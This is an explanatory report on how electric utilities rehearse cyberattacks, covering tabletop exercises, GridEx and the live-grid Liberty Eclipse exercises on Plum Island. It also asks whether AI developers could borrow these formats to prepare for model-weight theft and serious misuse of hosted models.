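# Power-grid cyber exercises as a model for AI developers' drills on model-weight theft and misuse

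## What an incident exercise is, and what utilities and AI developers would rehearse

An incident exercise is a planned rehearsal of an emergency. The people who would handle the real event work through an invented one while observers record what goes wrong. Electric utilities rehearse cyberattacks this way, either around a table or on working equipment. AI developers could rehearse for the theft or misuse of their models. An intruder could copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A customer could also use a model to prepare grave harm, such as a large-scale cyberattack.

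AI developers may be able to copy the format of utilities' exercises, but it is a separate question whether the evidence about those exercises applies to their own. A format can be easy to copy even when nobody knows whether it will work in another industry. Few published works compare the two industries directly, so much of any answer has to rest on inference.

### What responders do

Incident response is the work of detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from a security incident. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to draw it as a circle: prepare; detect and analyse; contain, eradicate and recover; then review what happened and prepare again. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the guidance, replaces the circle, which dates from a time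 when incidents were fairly rare and responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long for an organisation to wait before learning from the incident. In the new model, governing, identifying risks and protecting systems continue in the background at all times, while incident response itself consists of detecting, responding and recovering.

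The old stage names are still useful because each describes a different job. Containment stops the incident from spreading. Eradication removes the attacker's foothold, for instance by deleting malware, disabling hijacked accounts and fixing the flaws that let the attacker in. Recovery restores systems from clean backups or rebuilds them. These jobs can conflict. Responders who leave an intruder in place may learn what they are after, but Nelson and colleagues warn that the intruder may use the delay to gain more access or break into other systems.

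Security staff can't settle such a conflict alone. Shutting down a critical service may need a decision from the organisation's leadership, and Nelson and colleagues also give roles to lawyers, press officers, human resources and the owners of the affected systems. *SoK* (Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026), a review that classifies 105 studies of what influences incident response, likewise treats response as a matter of people and organisation as well as technology. Its selection favours the first two, because it excludes papers whose main contribution was a new technology or process. Still, the role of people and organisation helps explain why so many exercises aim at coordination.

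### From discussion to full-scale practice

The standard American terms for exercises come from the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA divides exercises into those in which people discuss a response and those in which they carry it out.

The best-known discussion format is the tabletop exercise, in which participants hear a scenario and say what they would do as it unfolds, without operating real systems. Three other formats are practice-based. In a drill, a team practises a single task, such as restoring one server from backup. In a functional exercise, participants do their jobs in real time in a realistic setting, though the movement of crews and equipment is usually simulated. In a full-scale exercise, they operate real or realistic equipment and carry out the response, often across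 several organisations.

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* classifies full-scale exercises as the largest kind of functional exercise, but notes that organisations use the terms differently. A company that reports having "exercised" its response plan may have carried it out or only talked it through, so it is worth asking which.

The people being exercised are called players. In a tabletop, a facilitator presents the scenario and keeps the discussion moving. Larger exercises need a staff of controllers, known as exercise control, to set the pace and keep play safe. Some controllers sit in a simulation cell and play everyone who isn't taking part, such as a vendor or a journalist. Evaluators record what the players do. Some exercises add a red team, which plays the attacker.

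Controllers drive the exercise with injects, pieces of scenario information that reach players at planned moments. The timed list of all the injects is the master scenario event list. FEMA also puts on it the actions that planners expect from players, and contingency injects, which controllers hold back in case the players miss something the rest of the exercise depends on. An invented extract for a utility's exercise might look like this:

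| Scenario time | Type | Event | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Inject | An alert shows an engineer's account logging in from an unfamiliar address | Analyst phones the engineer |
| 02:20 | Inject | A controller playing the engineer denies having logged in | Analyst disables the account |
| 02:35 | Expected action | Security team warns the control room | Control room checks for unexplained commands |
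| 02:50 | Contingency inject | A controller playing a vendor reports odd traffic from the utility | Security team returns to the log-in it overlooked |

Afterwards the players hold a hot wash, an immediate discussion of what went well and badly, and the controllers and evaluators hold a separate debrief. Their notes feed the after-action report, a written account of what the exercise showed and what the organisation should change. FEMA wants each change to have an owner, a deadline and someone to track it until it is done. An organisation that skips this follow-up can find the same fault every year.

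FEMA also wants objectives that evaluators can check. Its example objective has city staff issue a public alert within 15 minutes of first hearing about a chemical spill. A response time should be measured like this, from one stated event to another. A claim that a team "responds in 15 minutes" means little unless readers know whether the time is measured from the break-in or the first alert, and whether it ends with a phone call or containment.

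### One suspicious log-in, rehearsed twice

Suppose the utility runs the log-in above as a tabletop. The facilitator describes the alert. The head of the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the company's networks and responds to alerts, says she would disable the account at once. An engineer objects that a contractor uses the same account for overnight maintenance. The lawyer asks whether the company must notify a regulator. The group then discovers that nobody in the room knows who has the authority to cut off all remote access at two in the morning.

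That is a valuable discovery for an afternoon's work, and tabletop exercises are good at producing discoveries like it. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024), a review of 14 papers, describes them as training communication, coordination and collaboration, and leaving technical skills to hands-on practice.

But the facilitator has already done the hardest part of the SOC's job by announcing that this log-in matters. In a real incident, the alert might not fire, or might sit unread among hundreds of others. The discussion also doesn't show whether disabling the account would end an open session.

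Times recorded in an exercise also don't reliably predict how fast a SOC would contain a real intruder, because injects can compress weeks of an incident into a few hours. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, ran 25 exercises for 743 participants, mostly students, on software that logs when each team reaches a milestone. Instructors can still use such logs to compare how teams work through a scenario.

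A utility can also run the same log-in as a full-scale exercise on a replica of its network. Exercise control gives the red team a working password. Granting the attackers a step in this way, so that the exercise reaches the stage the players need to practise, is called white carding. The red team then logs in unannounced. An analyst might spot the log-in after forty minutes and disable the account, then find that the red team has created a second one. Evaluators can measure the time from log-in to first alert, and from first alert to containment. They can also see whether a tool fails or a written procedure proves impossible to follow.

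Utilities face that last risk. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2021) found that most incident response guidelines covered reporting chains and organisational processes but included little on how to fix the problem. A team could do well in a tabletop exercise with such a plan and then not know how to repair the affected systems. The paper recommends regular training on simulators that closely resemble the control networks utilities use. *Methods for Actors in the Electric Power System* (2020) sets out plans for such a simulator, on which trainers could launch various attacks against a simulated grid.

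Full-scale practice also has limits. Exercise control handed over the password, so the exercise did not test how hard it would have been to steal. Players who know an exercise is under way are probably more alert than on an ordinary night. Each run follows only one path, so a team that catches this red team may miss the next.

### Three meanings of "red team"

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) defines the red team in an incident exercise as a team that simulates attacks to help defenders find effective strategies in a real operational setting. Penetration testers are often called red teams too, and they use many of the same techniques, but they aim to find ways into a system and report them so that the owner can close them. Defenders need not take part in a penetration test. NIST makes a similar distinction, reserving the word "test" for systems and "exercise"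 for plans and the people who carry them out.

AI developers, by contrast, mostly use "red teaming" to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of practitioners, one risk manager compares the work to content moderation. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses "red teaming campaign" for a scoped effort to test a particular model, system or area of concern.

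Researchers disagree about how closely AI red-teaming is related to older forms of red-teaming. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites experts who think attacking a model with prompts is closer to stress-testing software than to red-teaming. Sinha and colleagues regard AI red-teaming as a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that the practice has shrunk from a critical-thinking exercise to a hunt for flaws in individual models.

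Red teaming can find a dangerous behaviour before release, which is worth doing, but it doesn't require anyone at the developer to notice an intruder, decide whether to cut off access, or work out whom to call. For incident response, that omission matters more than the dispute. A company could report thousands of hours of red teaming without ever having rehearsed an incident.

### The three incidents

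In a cyberattack on a utility, the company loses control of grid equipment and its customers may lose power. The attack can begin in the office. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* reports that the most devastating attacks on grids up to 2021 all exploited people, through deceptive emails or doctored downloads. The attack becomes dangerous when the attacker reaches operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that control physical equipment. Control-room operators may notice first, when breakers open without a command, or the security operations center (SOC) may detect the intruder earlier. To contain the attack, the utility cuts the attacker off from the OT, if necessary by isolating the control network and running equipment by hand. *Towards a Comprehensive Framework for Cyber-Incident Response Decision Support in Smart Grids* (2024) refers to the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid in pointing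 out that there may be little time to decide.

Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of model weights out of the developer's control. Unlike in a blackout, customers see no change. The developer still has its model but has lost sole possession of it. Its security operations centre (SOC) may notice an unusual transfer of data, but the first warning could also come from outside, such as from a law enforcement agency that finds the copy. Containment means stopping the transfer before it finishes. After that, the developer can remove the intruder from its network but cannot disable the copy.

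In serious misuse of a hosted model, a user gets the model to help cause or prepare grave harm while the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Third parties bear most of the losses. The developer's monitoring staff may spot a suspicious pattern of requests, or a victim may trace an attack to the model. To contain the misuse, the developer can suspend accounts, block certain kinds of request or, at the extreme, withdraw the model. The user may still return under another name, or may already have what they wanted.

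Nelson and colleagues define an incident broadly enough to cover grid attacks, weight theft and model misuse. Their definition includes threats to the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information and systems, as well as violations of acceptable-use policies. A grid attack mainly threatens integrity and availability, weight theft breaches confidentiality, and misuse violates acceptable-use policies. This classification is an inference, since Nelson and colleagues wrote for organisations in general. It suggests that an exercise borrowed from utilities will fit AI developers badly when it reaches recovery, because restoring power is a clear goal, while it is much less clear what recovery means after weights have been stolen.

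### What a developer might take from the utilities

One view is that developers should copy sector-wide coordination exercises, of which GridEx, the continent-wide simulation for the North American grid, is the leading example. A serious incident involves competitors, suppliers and government agencies, so staff need to know beforehand whom to call and what they may tell them. A second view is that coordination is easier than responding to a live attacker, which people learn only through practice. In a discussion, everyone can assume that the alert fires and the fix works, so developers should follow Liberty Eclipse, in which utility staff defend a live test grid against a red team. A third view is that, for weight theft, the money and staff would do more good in prevention, for instance in reaching the higher security levels that researchers have proposed for protecting model weights. If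 a stolen copy can't be recalled, even an excellent response may come too late.

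## The case for sector-wide exercises: GridEx

Hundreds of companies own parts of the North American grid, but the parts are physically connected. When one company switches off a line, power shifts onto its neighbours' lines almost at once. After a wide blackout, the companies have to agree on who restores which line and in what order, because reconnecting too much load too early can cause another blackout. A utility with excellent security staff may still remain without power if a neighbouring utility makes a mistake or doesn't respond.

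People who favour sector-wide exercises start from this dependence. They argue that responses to large incidents fail because of poor coordination, and that organisations coordinate well only with people they have worked with before and plans they have already used. A plan may list an outdated phone number. Two utilities may each have a sensible plan that relies on the same contractor, and if they rehearse alone, they will probably not discover the conflict until a real incident.

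GridEx is the industry's largest attempt to act on that argument. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the bulk power system, holds it every two years through its Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which shares threat information among utilities. Kate Ledesma, then a manager at E-ISAC, set out the organisers' case in *GridEx*, an October 2021 article in Security Magazine. She stressed the chance to work with neighbouring utilities and with reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across whole regions. She also wrote that past participants consistently found the exercise helpful, though this is their own assessment of their progress.

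The organisers' best example of the need for sector-wide exercises is communications. In GridEx VI, held in November 2021, participants found that a combined cyber and physical attack left communications "severely strained", enough to "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*. Repair crews need phone and data links to restore power, while phone networks need power once their batteries and generators run down. A utility rehearsing alone has to guess how long its phone company would last, but it can ask if the phone company is also in the exercise.

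GridEx's organisers choose what fails, and they deliberately disrupted communications in the previous exercise, GridEx V. A communications breakdown during an exercise is therefore weak evidence about how real phone networks would hold up. It is better evidence about the utilities, because their staff find out which of their procedures depended on a working phone.

### One scenario, hundreds of local versions

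GridEx began in November 2011 with 75 organisations. NERC had first conceived it as a tabletop exercise for industry and government, and had Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear facilities, in mind when it built the first scenario. In 2013 a rifle attack on the Metcalf substation in California caused more than $15 million in damage. Because of such events, the organisers decided to combine cyber and physical attacks. Ledesma writes in Security Magazine that later scenarios included ransomware, compromised suppliers, malware in industrial control systems and explosions at gas pipelines.

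Utilities differ too much in equipment and staffing for a single script to work for all of them. E-ISAC's planning team therefore writes the core scenario and exercise materials, and planners at each organisation use them to design and run their own exercise, as ASIS International's *Mass Emergency Planning Exercise Tests Resilience to Coordinated Converged Attacks* (2024) describes for the 2023 round. For example, a utility that owns no gas-fired plants can drop the pipeline explosion, and one that has just changed its control software can direct the attack at that software. The local planners then arrange the injects in order on their own master scenario event list.

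In what the organisers call distributed play, staff take part from their usual workplaces over two days. They receive injects in sequence while a control cell near Washington follows the whole exercise. SANS, a security training company, describes this arrangement for the most recent round in its *Welcome to GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*. That round also had an objective on backup communications.

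How much practice GridEx provides depends on the utility. Ledesma calls it a functional exercise. Daniel Graham, the security chief of a North Dakota power co-operative, calls it full-scale, and the co-operatives' national association calls it a tabletop. Each label is probably right for some participants. Jesse Sythe, who now manages GridEx at E-ISAC, coordinated five rounds at a Connecticut control centre and built scenarios on a full-fidelity simulator there, according to Gate 15's *E-ISAC’s Jesse Sythe on GridEx, Resilience, Fromage, and MTV!* (2026). At another utility, a facilitator might read the same inject aloud in a meeting room, so knowing that a utility took part reveals little about what its staff had to do.

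Organisers make the scenario harder than most players can handle. NERC designed GridEx IV, the 2017 exercise, to overwhelm even organisations with the most stringent security, according to Daily Energy Insider's *More than 6,000 stakeholders participate in NERC grid security exercise*. Players probably tolerate the difficulty because participation is voluntary and play is, as Ledesma describes it, "no-fault". NERC also enforces the industry's standards, and few executives would volunteer their staff for such a hard exercise if they expected NERC to punish poor results.

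AI developers could borrow this division of labour fairly easily. Competing companies could rehearse the same theft scenario without sharing their network diagrams or weak points, which only each company's local planners need to know. This is an inference from how GridEx works, and it applies only to the format of the exercise.

### GridEx VII, move by move

The organisers divide the scenario into blocks called moves. GridEx VII, in November 2023, ran from Move 0 to Move 4. Each organisation adapts the scenario, so the moves differ between control rooms. The following example is invented for an imaginary utility, but it uses the kinds of events that GridEx planners have written for past exercises.

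In Move 0, before the main action, E-ISAC warns its members about a tampered software update for a common type of substation controller. The utility's security operations center checks whether the utility owns any of these controllers and finds forty, but nobody is sure who has the authority to order them offline.

The attack starts in Move 1. Two substations stop responding to commands, and the control room sends crews to operate them by hand. The security operations centre links the failures to the earlier warning and has to decide how much to tell the reliability coordinator before it has proof. If it waits, neighbouring utilities may install the same update.

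In Move 2, gunfire damages a transformer at a third substation. The sheriff closes the site as a crime scene, so the repair crew can't get in. The utility's plan has one page on repairing transformers and another on calling the police, but neither covers what to do when the police keep a repair crew out.

On the second day, in Move 3, the mobile phone network goes down. Staff switch to satellite phones but find that their number for the neighbouring utility is out of date. They eventually reach the utility by radio, through a third company.

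By Move 4 the attackers have stopped and the companies are competing for help. Three utilities want the same spare transformer. Executives have to decide whether to restore power first to a hospital, a military base or the compressor station that supplies gas to a power plant, and the right choice depends partly on what neighbouring utilities restore first.

Very little of this depends on technical skill. The fictional utility has problems with authority, access and contact details, which is where the organisers believe real responses fail. But the organisers also write the scenario, so its lessons about coordination reflect the problems they chose to include.

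### The executives' exercise

Control-room staff can't solve some of these problems, so the organisers hold a separate, invitation-only tabletop exercise for chief executives and senior American and Canadian officials. In Security Magazine, Ledesma writes that it covers the policy decisions and extraordinary measures needed to restore the grid after a severe cross-border attack.

The GridEx VII tabletop ran in four acts. The resulting recommendations covered voice and data communications, coordination between industry and the federal governments, and how to handle long disruptions to energy markets, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*.

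A market shutdown shows why executives need their own exercise. In much of North America, an electricity market determines which power stations run each hour and what they earn. If an attack stops the market for weeks, operators can still order stations to run, but somebody has to decide who pays the stations and how much. A shift supervisor can't make that decision, and a company's response plan is unlikely to cover it.

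Recommendations at this level are slow to carry out because several governments and industries have to agree. The tabletop's participants met again the following March and agreed on the recommendations in E-ISAC's report. Manny Cancel, then head of E-ISAC, told reporters that lessons were no use unless people put them into practice. He said several companies had already begun to do so, and E-ISAC was drawing up an action plan for the rest.

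### GridEx VIII: more players, shorter exercises

GridEx VIII took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with the executive tabletop on the 20th. The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. More than 370 organisations took part, up 48% from about 250 in 2023. E-ISAC also counted 70% more small and medium-sized utilities, according to the American Public Power Association (2025), which represents publicly owned utilities. NRECA's *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill* reported that the number of electric co-operatives taking part, many of them small, rose from 35 to 77.

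The rise looks less dramatic when compared with 2019, when GridEx V had more than 500 organisations and 7,000 participants, by Ledesma's count. Unless the organisers have changed how they count, the 2025 exercise recovered only part of the participation GridEx had lost since then.

Two new formats made it easier for small utilities to join. *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025) describes GridEx-in-a-Box as a package of two short scenarios, one cyber and one physical, with abbreviated event lists that a small planning team can choose from. The other format is a tabletop exercise supplied as a slide deck with facilitator notes. Utilities that missed the November dates can use both later. They can also use them to meet NERC's requirements for testing response plans, so they have a reason to take part that has little to do with coordination.

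Small utilities are the most likely to need outside help in a serious incident, so by the organisers' own argument they have the most to gain. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association said the association had made a particular effort to bring in members that seldom get to exercise their plans. But a small utility that works through a slide deck in its own meeting room may never speak to a neighbouring utility. It will learn something about its own plan but miss the contact with other organisations that justified a continent-wide exercise. The figure of 370 doesn't separate these utilities from those that played for two days.

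Even the full version of GridEx has not always given participants practice in communicating with other organisations. In NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx IV Lessons Learned* (2018), 22% of survey respondents reported that the exercise had given them no effective chance to practise external communications. That is a large share for an exercise whose main purpose is to get organisations talking to each other, though the survey covers the 2017 exercise and the organisers have run four more rounds since.

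### Drones, bases and phone calls

NERC released its lessons report on GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). The report covers distributed play, the executive tabletop, and improvements planned for GridEx IX in 2027. The NERC summary republished in ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* contains three recommendations.

NERC wants American and Canadian defence installations to work with the power industry to reach a shared understanding of how much reliable electricity the installations need and what puts it at risk. This would help with the last decision in the invented scenario above, because a utility can't sensibly rank a military base against a hospital without knowing what the base does or how long its generators last. NERC also recommends better communication between reliability coordinators, who know the state of the grid in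 a large emergency, and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which the industry's chief executives deal with senior federal officials.

The third recommendation concerns drones. Unmanned Airspace's *NERC* reported that in the tabletop, several drones attacked a nuclear power station and a transformer station, and operators had to cut off power to many customers. Participants found that government agencies had issued different guidance. Utilities weren't sure which detection equipment they could legally use, let alone what they could do about a drone approaching a substation. NERC asked the two federal governments to identify lawful technology, consolidate the guidance and clarify what help they would give during an attack.

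NERC's spokeswoman, Kimberly Mielcarek, told Utility Dive that American aviation rules treat drones like any other aircraft, with very few exceptions for intercepting them. Utilities can watch the traffic near their sites, but can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". A utility cannot remove that restriction by practising on its own, so the organisers can fairly present it as a problem to discuss with government officials.

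The exercise probably didn't uncover the problem, though. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told Utility Dive that it was already seeking policy changes to let companies intercept drones over their property. GridEx was still useful because it gave the industry a vivid example and an audience of officials.

### Did the exercises cause the changes?

An exercise like GridEx can lead to reform by exposing a weakness that people had missed, or by giving people who already wanted the change a deadline and a reason to meet. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these explains a reform credited to GridEx, because organisations rarely publish what they were planning beforehand.

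The best-known example is Cyber Mutual Assistance, a programme through which a utility under cyberattack can ask other utilities for specialists and equipment. The industry traces it to GridEx III, held in November 2015. The exercise may well have brought the programme forward, since simulating attacks on many utilities at once quickly shows how few specialists each one has. But the case that the programme would not otherwise exist is weak. Utilities had been lending each other repair crews after storms for decades, and in December 2015, a month after the exercise, attackers cut power to parts of Ukraine. It is hard to say whether the exercise or the real attack persuaded executives to support the programme.

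During GridEx V, in 2019, players activated Cyber Mutual Assistance and used it to share information and resources in both regional and national play, as Ledesma recounts in Security Magazine. The exercise clearly gave them a chance to rehearse an arrangement that might otherwise have sat unused until an emergency. It did not show whether a utility would lend out its best analysts during a real attack, when it might need them the next day.

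The Resilient Communications Drill's link to GridEx is better documented. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Connected Under Pressure* (2026) announced the drill for September 2026 and attributed it to lessons from GridEx and Clear Path, the department's own exercise series. The department runs the drill with E-ISAC. Each organisation agrees on a time with at least two others and contacts them over its emergency communication systems. There is no scenario to discuss, and the average drill should take about 15 minutes. Organisations can also use it to review their lists of primary, alternate, contingency and emergency (PACE) channels.

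Here the exercises look more like a cause. After GridEx VI, NERC wrote of an "urgent need to consider technical alternatives" to the systems that grid operators normally use, as Utility Dive reported. The drill addresses that finding, and its sponsor names GridEx as a source. Some of the credit belongs to Clear Path, though, and backup communications are a standard concern in emergency planning, so the department might have had the same idea without either exercise.

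The drill's small scale is also part of its appeal. A 15-minute call can reveal that an emergency phone doesn't work, just as a two-day exercise might, and an organisation can repeat the call whenever it replaces a handset. Because the parties agree on the time in advance, the drill tests the equipment and contact details better than it tests whether anyone would answer an unexpected call at two in the morning.

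Four exercises in a row, from GridEx V to GridEx VIII, have produced lessons about communications. A critic could say that the industry keeps recording the same lesson without acting on it. The organisers could reply that the problems have changed, from backup equipment to the links between particular organisations, and that harder scenarios will always expose new weak points. Both could be partly right. The published recommendations do not settle the question, because they describe what people should do but don't measure how well communications worked from one exercise to the next.

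The clearest example of a recommendation leading to a result concerns GridEx itself. After GridEx VII, participants wanted an exercise that was easier for different kinds of organisation to join, and more Canadian involvement. The organisers added the two short formats, and participation rose in both groups. The link is convincing because the organisers could make the change themselves. They had very little control over what was done about drones. Congress expanded the powers of state and local police to deal with drones in a defence law signed in December 2025, after GridEx VIII but before NERC had published its recommendations. A law of that size takes months to draft, so the exercise can hardly have caused it.

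### "It doesn't test the defences"

GridEx may not show whether a utility can keep an attacker out. Players learn from an inject, a scripted message, that malware has reached a substation. Nobody has to break in, and the exercise doesn't involve the utility's firewalls and monitoring tools unless local planners add them. A utility with a badly protected network could therefore do very well if its staff knew whom to contact.

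The organisers answer that they built GridEx for another purpose. In Ledesma's account, NERC designed the first scenario to check how ready the industry was to respond to a cyber incident and to strengthen utilities' crisis response. The scenario assumes that some defences have failed because some would fail if a capable state attacked hundreds of companies. Utilities can hire penetration testers to look for ways in, but the testers can't show them whether a reliability coordinator, a sheriff and a phone company will work together on the second day of a blackout. Launching real attacks on a working grid's control systems to make the exercise more realistic would also be reckless.

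This is a good answer for prevention, but it is less convincing for detection and eradication. GridEx largely shares the tabletop's weakness here because staff, even when they play at their own desks, don't have to spot the malware or prove that they have removed it.

After an attack on the grid, restoration may take days and involve dozens of organisations, so good coordination can still help even if the first alert came late. An AI developer that used GridEx to prepare for model-weight theft would be assuming that coordination can also help after a late alert, but the attacker may need only to finish copying a file before anyone inside the company notices.

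## The case for practice against a live attacker: Liberty Eclipse

People who favour practice against a live attacker object that in GridEx, as in tabletops, players don't have to detect the attack themselves. They argue that people learn what their tools show them, and whom to call, only when something is happening to a system they are running. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, similarly argues that government agencies need realistic exercises as well as checklists and response plans.

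An exercise in November 2018 gives the argument some support. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) reports that researchers defending a test grid mistook an ordinary grid anomaly for an attack and spent a whole day investigating it. A tabletop exercise would probably not have produced that mistake.

*Does practice make perfect?*, a 2024 conference talk from Idaho National Laboratory, points out in its abstract that few grid operators would allow even simulated attacks on their live systems. The US Department of Energy therefore lends utilities a grid to practise on.

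### A grid that can safely fail

The grid is on Plum Island, off the north-eastern tip of Long Island, New York. It carries live power but is not connected to the national grid, according to the Department of Energy's *Liberty Eclipse* page, so a successful attack can black out a substation without affecting customers. The grid has about a dozen substations with up-to-date equipment of the kind that electric co-operatives use (NRECA, 2026).

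In the slides for the talk, Megan Culler (2024) divides the utility staff into two teams. The operations centre keeps the power on, monitors the health of the system and manages generation with a balancing authority, the body that matches supply to demand. The SOC monitors the office and OT networks and responds to the red team. The organisers play the balancing authority, build the test grid and staff a white cell, which controls the exercise.

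Idaho National Laboratory leads the red team. *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) reports that the red team's members for the 2025 exercise came from national laboratories, utilities and international partners, and that they began designing attacks months in advance, using current intelligence about real attackers. After each period of attack, the red team tells the players what it did, and the players explain what they saw and how they responded. The Department of Energy's *Practicing Defense and Resilience at Liberty Eclipse* (2024) describes these discussions as a way to learn from both failed and successful defences.

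National Guard cyber units train alongside the utilities. Most of their experience is with office IT, so they also get lessons in operational technology (OT) and time with substation equipment. A governor or the federal government might send them to help after a real attack, when they would have little time to learn how protective relays work.

### From a discussion in Newport to a live grid

The Department of Energy has used the name Liberty Eclipse for very different exercises, so any claim about its value needs a date. The first, in December 2016, was a day-and-a-half discussion in Newport, Rhode Island, with nearly 100 participants, according to the department's *Liberty Eclipse Exercise Summary Report* (2017). They discussed a hypothetical cyberattack that had cut power to 16.7 million customers, but did not have to restore a substation. The full report, *Liberty Eclipse Energy*, concluded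 that federal agencies needed to define their roles more clearly and that governments and energy companies should update their emergency contact lists every year.

The live grid came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2015 DARPA (2015) asked researchers for tools to help engineers restore power within seven days of a cyberattack too severe for utilities to recover from alone. It named the programme Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS).

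RADICS focused on black start, restarting a grid without outside power. Engineers use a small diesel generator to energise one substation, then use that substation to energise the next, extending what they call a crank path. NERC has kept black start out of GridEx because it would leave many participants with too little to do, according to NERC planning documents cited in *DOE to vet grid's ability to reboot after a cyberattack* (Sobczak, 2018). On Plum Island, the red team stayed on the network during the restart and kept breaking what the engineers had repaired. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid*, Brian Lynn, a trainer at the grid operator PJM, compared this to repairing damage from a hurricane "while it's still on top of you".

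DARPA ran seven of these exercises, the first two in laboratories and the rest on the island. The fourth, in November 2018, was also the second half of that year's Liberty Eclipse. The first half, a tabletop exercise in October, ended with a fictional president declaring a grid emergency. One of the orders that followed was to keep a particular building powered at all costs, and this became the players' task on the island. Reporting from the site in *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*, Sobczak (2018) wrote that the players worked with live 13.2-kilovolt wires and that inflatable air dancers, like those at car dealerships, showed whether the building had power.

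A few days into the exercise, the staff of the two mock utilities began sharing threat reports with each other, according to CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*. This coordination, which is supposed to be GridEx's strength, developed here because one utility needed power from the other.

At the last RADICS exercise, in October 2020, staff from utilities and the National Guard ran the new tools without relying on the researchers who had built them. That year's Liberty Eclipse was a separate set of online discussions. The Department of Energy's *U.S. DOE CESER Energy Sector Exercises 2020 End of Year Report* announced further investment in a "sandbox" where industry and government could train on real equipment. The first full-scale exercise under the Liberty Eclipse name followed in 2022.

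### Did anyone measure how fast the power came back?

In November 2018 the players had the critical building powered at the end of the seventh day, which met DARPA's seven-day goal. The exercise's design influenced that timing, so it is not a reliable measure of how quickly they could restore power. The exercise itself lasted seven days, and Walter Weiss, who managed RADICS, had the red team launch harder attacks whenever the defenders were doing well. Defense One concluded that the players were "nearly foreordained to meet their goal by a whisker's margin".

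Even the end point of the recovery is unclear. The players had already restored power to the building by the sixth day, when a new attack disabled one of the two utilities. At another RADICS exercise, the grid went down again moments after the power came back. Anyone timing a recovery like this would have to define how long the power must stay on before it counts as restored.

DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), the agency's account of the finished programme, gives no restoration times. It does report that one piece of software can build a working model of a grid in seconds or minutes instead of several days. That could help engineers a great deal, but it doesn't show how much sooner customers would get their power back.

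DARPA was testing tools and wanted to find their limits, so none of this is a failure on its part. An attacker who adapts to the defenders gives them better practice but makes it very hard to compare teams' times.

### What went wrong on the island

Culler's most important lesson is that the SOC detected the red team on OT systems but had no idea what the activity meant for the grid, and it wasn't clear how the SOC should warn the operators. An analyst might see a command going to a relay without knowing that the relay protects the only line to a hospital. Culler traces the gap to the two utility teams' different priorities, since the SOC wants to block bad traffic while the operators want to keep the system stable and the power on.

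Participants in later exercises reported the same problem. Kaber Esplin, the IT manager of a Utah co-operative, told NRECA in 2026 that the SOC had seen an alert but the operators hadn't known what it meant for the grid. Ronald Navarra of the Guam Power Authority told the American Public Power Association that fast, structured communication between the two groups was essential to limiting the damage. These accounts suggest that the problem is common among utilities, but they don't show that the training fails, since many of the players change from year to year.

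Tabletop exercises also found this gap, without a live attacker. In 2018 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, held one-day tabletops at three utilities. Its report, *Cyber Security Forensics for Industrial Control Systems* (2018), found that any cyber incident affecting OT would require IT and OT staff to share knowledge, and recommended training each group in the other's work. A utility that only wants to know whether it has this gap can find out in a day, in its own offices.

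The better argument for the island is that exercises there produce failures people wouldn't think to discuss. In one RADICS exercise, the attackers dimmed a device's screen, and repair crews wasted time on equipment that seemed dead. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator would give the trick away by describing the dimmed screen. Some of DARPA's tools worked but presented their findings in a form that grid operators couldn't easily use, a problem that is hard to discover without an operator who needs the information.

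Culler also found that analysts preferred tools they already knew. The organisers had supplied others, including Security Onion, a free package for monitoring networks, but players struggled to set tools up, interpret the alerts and see the whole network. Janak, Chee and colleagues (2021) report something similar from RADICS in *Talking After Lights Out*. They built an emergency communications network with its own chat feature, but an app that participants already used eventually replaced that feature. Culler advises letting players use their normal tools, while treating the exercise as a chance to try new ones. By October 2023, utilities could bring their own hardware and software configurations to the island.

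The organisers gave the red team some working passwords and let it plant code in advance, a practice called white carding, so that it could show a complete attack in a short time. Some players objected that this was cheating. Others changed the passwords without following the exercise's change-request procedure. Changing a stolen password is one of the first things a responder should do in a real incident, so their instinct was sound even though it disrupted the scenario. Culler recommends explaining white carding better beforehand.

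She also warns that players learn less if they block the red team at the first sign of access, and suggests measuring how many attacks they detect instead of how many they block. This makes sense when places are scarce and utilities rarely see the later stages of an attack, but holding off on blocking could also teach players to hesitate. Organisers could instead let the team block the attacker, record the time, and use a white card to restore the attacker's access. This idea is inferred from Culler's lessons and is not one of her proposals.

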